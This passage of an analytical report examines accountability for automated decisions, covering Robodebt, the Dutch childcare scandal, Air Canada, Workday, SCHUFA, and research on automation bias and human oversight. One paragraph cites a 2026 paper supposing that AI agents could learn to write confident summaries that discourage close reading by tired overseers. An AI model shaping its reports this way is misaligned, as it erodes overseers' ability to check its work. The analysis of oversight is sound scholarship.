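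Many people objected. Colleen Taylor, a Centrelink compliance officer, warned senior managers in 2017 that the agency was raising false debts. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that reviewed benefit decisions, ruled in March 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so his ruling applied only to that case and was not made public. Later that year, the government did not renew his appointment. In 2018, a law firm sent the government draft advice that the method was unlawful, but officials never asked for a final version. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, more than four years after the trials began, when it was about to concede a test case in court.

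By then it had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million, according to the judge who approved a settlement in 2021. The Royal Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled, which he denies, and that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department, did nothing of substance when she learned of the legal problems. In 2024, a separate investigation found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had broken the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. The national anti-corruption commission first declined to investigate six people Holmes had referred to it, then reversed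 its decision in February 2025. Taxpayers have covered most of the cost, through refunds, a first settlement of A$112 million, and a further A$475 million that the government agreed to pay in September 2025.

Robodebt left people with nobody to hold responsible, even though it didn't rely on advanced AI. Its central step was to divide a number by 26, which anyone could understand and predict. Matthias's argument therefore can't explain the gap, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's can, because they expect gaps in any large bureaucracy, including one with no learning software. Königs would be right that careless people were still to blame, since Holmes could name them. But she named them more than three years after the scheme ended, using legal powers that people with debt notices didn't have. Until then, the main failures were in public accountability and active responsibility.

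### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and can later reclaim the money. For years, it applied an all-or-nothing rule. A parent who received €8,000 and had to pay €2,000 herself, but could prove only €1,800 of that, could lose the entire €8,000. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros, and officials who suspected deliberate fraud often refused them a payment plan.

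From 2013, a risk model trained on past examples of correct and incorrect applications scored new ones, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the reviewers saw the score but not the reasons for it. They therefore did not know what to check, and could not have explained to a mother why they had picked her.

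The model was only one cause of the harm. Fraud investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents, such as about 300 who used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven. The all-or-nothing rule, which was people's interpretation of the law, turned small errors into large debts. Those debts would have been just as unreasonable with a perfectly fair model, though spread more evenly.

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the Eindhoven parents, began challenging the tax authority in 2014. In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised its treatment of them and called for compensation. The same year, Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in an internal memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, and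 journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept asking questions. The tax authority dropped the all-or-nothing rule in 2019, about 14 years after the benefit began. By 2025, the government had recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts, which had upheld the harsh rule for years. This is the problem of many hands. So many institutions were at fault that no single person's share looked decisive. In January 2021, public prosecutors decided not to open a criminal case against the tax authority. A week later, the prime minister, Mark Rutte, and his whole cabinet resigned over the scandal, two months before a scheduled election. Rutte's party won the election, and he remained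 prime minister.

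## What courts and laws require of automated decisions

Someone harmed by an automated decision can go to court or a regulator, where the philosophical question of who is responsible matters less. A judge can order a company to pay without finding anyone morally to blame. People who are harmed may want money, an explanation, or a chance to have the decision changed, but few laws provide all three.

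### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the chatbot linked to a page stating that they could not. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied for the reduction within days. The airline refused, though a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

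In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. It applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation, under which a company that owes someone a duty of care must pay if it carelessly makes a false or misleading statement and the person loses money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this argument "a remarkable submission". It held Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website.

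Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, but the tribunal could decide the case without knowing why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, and the airline's own web page contradicted it. When software refuses someone a loan, that person rarely has such clear evidence.

The case has less legal weight than its fame suggests. Business Law Today notes that a tribunal, not a court, decided it, and the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also argued that its fare conditions protected it, but lost that point because it did not submit the relevant conditions. A company that can produce a clear disclaimer might do better.

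The refund shop would have an even weaker defence. If its policy promises a refund for a cracked kettle, the shop owes the customer £40 under their contract, however carefully it chose the software that refused her.

### A software supplier and its customers' applicants

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's platform and got none of them. In one case he applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. He sued Workday rather than the employers. Workday replied that US laws against job discrimination cover employers and employment agencies, and that it only supplies software.

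In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California let a job discrimination case against Workday, a software supplier, go ahead. The federal discrimination laws at issue count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. Judge Rita Lin held that a supplier can be such an agent if its customers hand it a task employers traditionally do, such as rejecting applicants, even if software carries out the task.

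Lin tested Workday's argument with a hypothetical case. A supplier sells employers a screening tool that it knows will reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers don't know this, so they are not guilty of intentional discrimination. If the law doesn't cover the supplier either, nobody is liable. Lin wrote that this was "the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address".

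At that stage Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't show that the software discriminated. Workday denies that it did, and told ITPro that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process" (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*). Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. The main remaining claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage, regardless of intent.

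The case moved forward during 2026 without reaching trial. Lin ruled that federal age-discrimination law covers job applicants, HR Dive reports. In July she refused Workday an early appeal on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She also let claims under California law proceed. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, the applicants had alleged a sufficient link to the state because Workday designs and runs its tools there.

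The applicants now want to sue on behalf of everyone the tools screened, possibly millions of people. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to refuse and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had already joined the age claim. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi* reports that she will hold a hearing on the larger group in March.

If the applicants win, Workday may have to pay them. But these laws would still not entitle a rejected applicant to an explanation or to have a person reconsider her application.

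### A credit score that counts as a decision

European data protection law does give people those rights, but companies disagreed about who had to honour them. The German credit agency SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, named in court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

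Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person state their case, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must also include suitable protections.

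In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that when the credit agency SCHUFA calculated a person's credit score, that was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on the score. The German court had found that a bank almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. A narrower reading of the law would have left people unprotected, because the lender might have had to explain its refusal without having the necessary information, and SCHUFA, which had that information, would have had no duty to provide it.

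According to Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, Article 22 now binds the credit agency, not just the lender. The CJEU did not decide whether OQ should have received her loan. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to establish whether the score played a determining role in her case and whether one of the exceptions applied.

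The same reasoning applies beyond credit. If a contractor sells fraud scores to a welfare agency, and caseworkers stop payments whenever the score is high, the contractor may be making the decision even though a caseworker signs the letter. But it is hard for the claimant to show how closely the caseworkers follow the score.

In February 2025, the CJEU ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula was not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see.

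The GDPR also provides for compensation, but the CJEU held in 2023 that people can claim it only if a breach of the regulation caused them some damage. Someone who lost a €10 phone contract might therefore get an explanation of the decision but very little compensation.

### Looser rules in Britain, and perhaps in the EU

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then relaxed its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations there no longer need to meet one of the three exceptions to make most significant automated decisions. They must still tell the person about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they want it. The older, stricter limits still apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health records or ethnicity.

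A British lender can therefore refuse loans automatically without first arguing that its contracts require automation. The applicant still has a right to a human review but has to ask for it. The Act defines a fully automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so a lender should not be able to avoid these duties by having a clerk click "approve" without reading the file.

The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025. It would rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, and make clear that a company can treat automation as necessary for a contract even when a person could have made the decision. The change needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

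### The EU AI Act

The GDPR gives rights to the people a decision affects, while the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, mostly puts duties on the organisations that build or supply a system ("providers") and those that use it ("deployers"). The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and deciding who gets public benefits, but would not include ordinary refund software.

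Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, disregard an output and stop the system. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

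Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision. The main exception is identifying people remotely, for example by face recognition, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A welfare agency could therefore let software stop payments and still argue that it complied, provided trained staff supervised the system and could intervene.

An organisation that breaks these duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The person who lost his benefits receives none of the fine and would have to seek compensation under another law. He can complain to the authority that enforces the Act, and Article 86 entitles him to a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision.

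Most of these requirements have yet to take effect. In July 2026, the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts.

### California's law on firing

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely on one primarily, a person must corroborate the decision. An employer can't use the output if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. These rules are narrower than a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone, which is how CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*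 describes the law.

The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on software, that a person corroborated the result, and whom she can contact. If she asks, the employer must also describe the data about her that the software used, but it doesn't have to hear an appeal.

Suppose a warehouse's software recommends firing a packer because she scanned too few parcels, but her scanner was broken for a week. The law allows the reviewer to corroborate the decision with the same data the software used. A reviewer who reads only the scanning records will confirm the low count and may never hear about the broken scanner.

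The state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce the law, and an employer faces a penalty of $500 per violation. An earlier version would also have let workers sue for damages, but the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed this right. They kept a provision on proof: once someone has shown that the employer used such a system in the decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

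The law doesn't define "primarily", according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, and much will depend on how that word is interpreted. The law also doesn't cover independent contractors or hiring, so it doesn't help applicants like Mobley. A broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have covered both hiring and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

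### Liability for defective software in the EU

The revised EU Product Liability Directive requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by their defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

Suppose the software in a heater misreads the temperature and sets fire to a flat. To hold the manufacturer liable, the tenant must show that the heater was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that an engineer made a mistake or could have predicted what the software would do. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after the sale. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

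The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. According to its preamble, purely financial loss and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. The directive therefore helps the tenant, but not someone wrongly refused a loan, a job or a benefit by software. A firm that uses the software without altering it is not normally liable under the directive, though it may be under other laws.

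### Who has the evidence

A tenant with a burnt heater can't easily find out what its software did. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the directive allows a court to order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it has. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the heater was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the fire, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can still try to disprove what the court presumes.

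The applicants in the Workday case have had much more trouble getting evidence. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe a ruling of 29 May 2026 on what Workday had to hand over. The applicants asked for the results of Workday's own bias tests. The judge refused because Workday's lawyers had selected the test data and used the results to give legal advice, which made the results confidential. The applicants also asked for data on the people who had applied to Workday's customers. The judge refused that too, because Workday had no right to demand the data from its customers. Some of those customers had meanwhile told the applicants to get the data from Workday.

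The applicants did obtain the reports that Workday files with the government about its own workforce. The reports are relevant because Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff, but they provide little information about thousands of other employers.

Maatman and colleagues, whose law firm writes for employers, advise companies to run bias tests under their lawyers' direction so that the results stay confidential. Confidentiality can encourage testing, because a company might not test at all if it expected to have to give the results to people suing it. But it also weakens the argument that software is easier to check for discrimination than a human manager, because people the software rejected may have to sue for years without seeing the results.

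Carelessness is also hard to prove when a system usually works. Suppose a delivery robot injures a pedestrian, and its owner shows that robots cause half as many injuries per mile as bicycle couriers. The pedestrian has no contract with the owner to sue under, and where the law requires proof of fault, a court may decide that using the robot was reasonable. If a courier had caused the injury by riding carelessly, the overall safety record of couriers would not have protected him, because the court would look at how he rode that day.

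### Contracts, insurance and small losses

Even when liability is clear, the organisation that pays may not be the one that caused the error. Software suppliers often cap their liability to business customers, for example at one year's fees. Suppose a shop with such a contract pays £10,000 a year for its refund software, and a faulty update wrongly refuses £40 refunds to 5,000 shoppers. The shop owes them £200,000 but can recover only £10,000 from the supplier.

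A small shop has little power to negotiate better terms and can't inspect the model. The supplier can fix the fault but has less financial reason to do so than the shop. Such a clause doesn't bind the shop's customers, because they never signed it. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to escape its liability to an injured person, but the directive doesn't cover unpaid refunds.

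The shop could insure itself, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much wider exclusion for other kinds of business policy, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. A firm without cover still owes the same amount, but a small one may go bankrupt before it pays everyone.

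Other insurers see a market in covering AI failures, and the German company Munich Re has sold such cover since 2018. Insurers can price it only if they know how often a system fails, so a firm that measures its system's error rate should find cover easier to buy.

Many losses are also too small to be worth a lawsuit. Moffatt paid C$125 in fees to recover C$650.88 in damages, and got the fees back, but waited about 15 months from the first refund request. A shopper in England who sues for £40 must pay a £35 court fee, which she loses if her claim fails. If a shop wrongly refuses to repay £40 to 960 people a year, it keeps £38,400 of their money, and perhaps none of them will sue.

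Group lawsuits exist partly because some claims are hard to bring alone. Hoff (2026) reports in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* that the Workday applicants argue separate suits are unrealistic because the case is so costly and complex. They also need each other's data, because one person with 100 rejections can't prove disparate impact from his own record.

To sue as a group, people must show that the court can answer the important questions for all of them at once. The applicants say it can, because Workday used the same screening technology for all its customers (Duane Morris, *The Class Action Weekly Wire*). Workday replies that they can't show the tools affected them all in the same way (Hoff 2026, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*). It also says that most customers never used one of the three features in dispute (Boursorama). If Judge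 Lin agrees with Workday, a supplier could reduce its risk of group lawsuits by letting each customer adjust the settings.

To challenge an automated decision, people also have to know that software was involved. Experts quoted by Boursorama suggest that there have been few lawsuits over hiring tools because many applicants don't know employers use them. Regulators can investigate without waiting for a complaint, and EU law lets approved consumer organisations sue on behalf of many people. In the United States, private suits matter more now because a 2025 executive order told federal agencies to stop pursuing disparate impact claims. Duane Morris contrasts that order with the Workday applicants' use of disparate impact in their lawsuit.

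### Does the law leave a gap?

Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible, Workday that the employers were, and SCHUFA that the banks were. None of them has succeeded so far. The judges applied old rules on misleading statements and agents, and a privacy law that already covered automated decisions, so they did not need new laws about AI. The District Court rejected Workday's suggestion that it wait for legislators, saying that Congress had dealt with the problem when it included agents in the definition of an employer.

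These rulings are good evidence that ordinary liability can reach the companies behind automated decisions, but weaker evidence that it does so reliably. Both Lin and the CJEU said that a narrower reading of the law would have left a gap, and Workday could still challenge Lin's reading on appeal after the case ends. Air Canada defended itself badly and lost over a small sum. A careful company with good records, well-drafted terms and no contract with the injured person would be harder to hold liable.

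Some harmful mistakes break no law. Suppose a hiring tool rejects a strong applicant because it can't read the two-column layout of her CV. If this doesn't put any protected group at a disadvantage, she probably has no claim in most of the United States, where employers may reject people for bad reasons. A manager who skimmed her CV could lawfully make the same mistake at one employer, but the tool could repeat it at every employer that uses it. In the EU, she could at least ask for a human to reconsider a fully automated rejection.

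In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to fill part of the gap. The directive would have made it easier to get evidence about high-risk systems and to prove that a company's fault had led to a harmful output, including in discrimination cases. In February 2025, the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

That proposal addressed the right problem, because most of the people in these cases could identify a company to sue but struggled to obtain the evidence or afford the case. California's rule that employers must prove how they used the software and the Product Liability Directive's disclosure rules are more useful than making AI a new kind of legal person, which would give companies the defence that Air Canada tried. Neither measure covers job applicants, and the people suing Workday still have to prove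 their case with data that Workday and its customers hold.

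## Whether human review catches the errors

The EU AI Act, California's law on firing and the argument for keeping a human in the loop all depend on people to correct software's mistakes. Engineers had to ask whether people can do this long before AI reached offices, because power stations and aircraft already ran largely on automatic control.

### The hardest cases and the least practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines the work left to people who supervise automated plants. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate everything they can. Operators keep the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which are often the hardest, and lose the routine work that kept them in practice.

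Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching a machine may handle the controls like a beginner. Her knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. She also lacks an up-to-date picture of what is happening. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who takes over in an emergency has no time for that and probably needs more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

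The refund shop could have the same problem if its software settles 95% of claims and sends the rest to a clerk. A clerk who has handled thousands of ordinary claims can tell when one is odd, but a new clerk who sees only the difficult 5% never learns what an ordinary claim looks like. Bainbridge reported a similar concern in 1983, that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

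It is also hard for an operator to check a computer that her company installed because it does the job better than she does. If the computer weighs more factors than she can, and faster, she can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Making her keep a log doesn't ensure that she pays attention, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are", and a clerk can likewise click "approve" 600 times without noticing what he is approving.

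Bainbridge's paper bases its argument on other people's studies. It mostly concerns control rooms, where a few minutes can matter, while a refund clerk can usually stop and think. But her main remedy, having operators run the process by hand for a short period each shift, would suit an office well. She adds that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

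### Why reviewers miss errors

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reviews decades of experiments. They describe complacency as checking a machine too little, which happens when other tasks compete for people's attention. Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's bad advice or to miss a problem because the machine gave no alert. Experts show both tendencies, and simple practice or instructions do not eliminate them.

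*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested 80 students who monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, half of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, students with the aid noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students took it about 65% of the time, although they had been told that the gauges were always correct and could see that the gauges contradicted the aid.

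Students in a laboratory have little at stake, but professionals make similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists' accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

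Reviewers also lose attention. Bainbridge cites research showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep watching for something that rarely happens. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers flew a simulated aircraft by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. The volunteers caught about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when its reliability kept changing. People who only had to watch the engines caught nearly all the failures, so a reviewer with no other duties may do much better than one who has other work to do at the same time.

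Reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for a tool in pictures of cluttered objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

If reviewers of refund decisions behaved in the same way, improving the software would make the reviewers less useful. If the software's error rate fell from 10% to 1%, reviewers would catch 7 of the 10 errors in every 1,000 decisions, compared with 84 of 100 before. Customers would still face fewer uncaught errors, 3 instead of 16, but nearly all of the gain would come from the software.

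Approval fatigue is the habit of agreeing to requests without reading them after seeing too many. Many AI agents ask for permission before they change a file or run a command. Anthropic wrote in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its programming agent approve 93% of these requests, but that figure alone doesn't prove fatigue, since most of the requests may deserve approval. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) gives better evidence, from 112 primary care clinicians who received automated reminders about their patients. Each extra reminder in a consultation made the clinicians 30% less likely to accept one, and they also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats.

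The clinicians were not part of an experiment, so patients who trigger many reminders may differ from others in other ways. The comparison with agents is also imperfect, because a tired doctor dismisses the software's warning while a tired user approves the agent's request. But in both cases people respond to the number of messages instead of their content.

### How people and AI perform together

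Reviewers who miss many errors could still be worth having if they catch more than they introduce. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how well people alone, an AI system alone and the two together performed. It put the results on a common scale called Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary.

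On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better than people (*g* = −0.54).

One of the experiments shows both results. People had to detect fake hotel reviews or identify birds, with help from an AI system that was 73% accurate. Working alone, people were 55% accurate on the reviews and 81% on the birds. With the AI's help, they reached 69% on the reviews, worse than the AI alone, and 90% on the birds, better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with the older research on clinicians,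 who did worse after seeing a formula's answer than if they had copied it.

On this evidence, a shop can expect its clerks to make fewer mistakes with useful software than without it. But if the software is more accurate than the clerks, letting them overrule it will probably add mistakes. Better software therefore weakens the case for human review, at least on accuracy.

The results varied too much to predict what will happen in any one office. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so few of them involved anything like current AI agents. About 85% of the results concerned choices between fixed options. When the task was to create something, such as a text or a picture, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.19), but there were so few of these results that the difference could be chance. The studies also mostly measured average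 performance. A reviewer who wrongly overrules ten £5 refunds and stops one mistaken payment of £5,000 would look harmful in a count of errors, even though she saved the shop 100 times the value of those refunds.

Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. Suppliers often offer these features as the way to make human review work, so a buyer should ask for evidence that the features help with the intended task.

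### Doctors who had worked with AI

If working with AI makes people worse at the work itself, a firm can't assume its current reviewers will be as good in a few years. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect, known as deskilling, at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date.

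The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

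The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other changes could explain it. Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Their examinations in the study nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. The fall was largest at the clinics that started with the highest rates, which would also happen if those rates were high partly by luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed.

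The detection rate with the software switched on is also puzzling. Doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of these examinations, no better than the 28.4% before they had the software. In 20 earlier trials, similar software had raised the rate by about 8 percentage points on average. One explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier trials exaggerated the software's benefit because their doctors, who also used AI on other patients, had become less careful when working without it.

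*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no decline at a hospital that had installed such software in half of its endoscopy units. The study compared 2,356 patients examined with the software between 2021 and 2023 with 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the software arrived stayed good when they worked without it, and the others showed no significant change. The study lasted much longer than the Polish one, but it covered a single hospital and was also observational.

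The evidence for deskilling among these doctors is therefore suggestive at best. A change in habits would also explain a fall within three months, after decades of practice, more easily than lost skill would. Budzyń and colleagues think that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and focused when they work without it. That would still harm patients, but doctors could recover from it more quickly than from lost skill.

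### Three critiques of human oversight

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules requiring human review can do harm. He examined 41 policies and found that they expect people to do things that, according to research, they generally can't, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes. An agency can then adopt a faulty or disputed system, point to the caseworker who reviews its outputs, and avoid the question of whether it should use the system at all. The caseworker is also easy to blame if something goes wrong.

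Green would require an agency to show, before it starts using an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable for the decision, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. The AI Act, by contrast, requires overseers to be aware of automation bias, although awareness alone has done little to prevent it in experiments.

His claim about what people can do is too strong as a general rule, because people improved on the AI when they were better at the task. But his proposal doesn't depend on people always failing. An agency whose caseworkers catch the software's mistakes should be able to show this in a trial.

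Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price object in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often require a human without saying what the human is for. Besides correcting errors, the human may be there to take over when the system breaks down, give reasons for a decision, treat the person affected with dignity or accept legal liability. She may also help people use the system, or slow it down so that mistakes don't spread. Sometimes her role is mainly to reassure the public or preserve a job.

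Correcting errors and hearing people's explanations are roles that need different people. A reviewer who corrects fraud scores needs training, evidence and time. A reviewer who hears a man explain why his sister sent him money needs to listen and be able to act on what she hears, but she need not understand the model. A caseworker with a target of 80 files a day can do neither well. The distinction also helps defenders of human review, because a reviewer who rarely catches errors may still be useful in another role. But lawmakers who require her for that reason should not count her as protection against errors.

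Mitchell and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper on AI agents that "oversight degrades the overseer" by wearing down the skills she needs. A supervisor has to follow an agent's plan, tools and long written reasoning, usually while doing her own work. They also fear that the damage could spread through training. If developers treat user approval as a sign of good work, and tired users approve whatever reads well, developers will train agents to write confident summaries that discourage close reading.

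Each step of this argument is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues did not measure the whole process. They cite users' own accounts of losing concentration and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither compares how many of an agent's mistakes a supervisor catches in her first week and after a year. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent acts and asks the user to authorise each step. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to authorise steps carefully.

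### Designs meant to do better

Researchers have proposed many ways to make review more effective, and they have tested some of them.

One way to help reviewers catch errors is to have them decide before they see the AI's answer. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues asked people to judge defendants in invented criminal cases with advice from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this design and two others, one that delayed the AI's answer and one that showed it only on request. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the AI's advice did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked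 best, so a firm that chooses its software by user satisfaction may reject them. Deciding first also means repeating most of the work, which few firms will want to pay for on every case.

Another design sends people only the cases where the software is uncertain. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) trained a system called CoDoC to choose whether to rely on an AI model or a doctor for each medical image. On past breast screening records from the UK, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual arrangement of two readers, missed no more cancers and cut the doctors' workload by 66%. This was a simulation, so it doesn't show how doctors would behave if they saw only the referred cases. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided parts of a task between people and AI in advance. The average result was positive (*g* = 0.22), but it could easily have been due to chance.

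Referral also has two built-in weaknesses. The reviewer never sees the software's confident errors, such as the refusals caused by courier delays, and she receives only the hard cases, which brings back Bainbridge's problem. A firm could reduce both weaknesses by also sending her some ordinary cases chosen at random.

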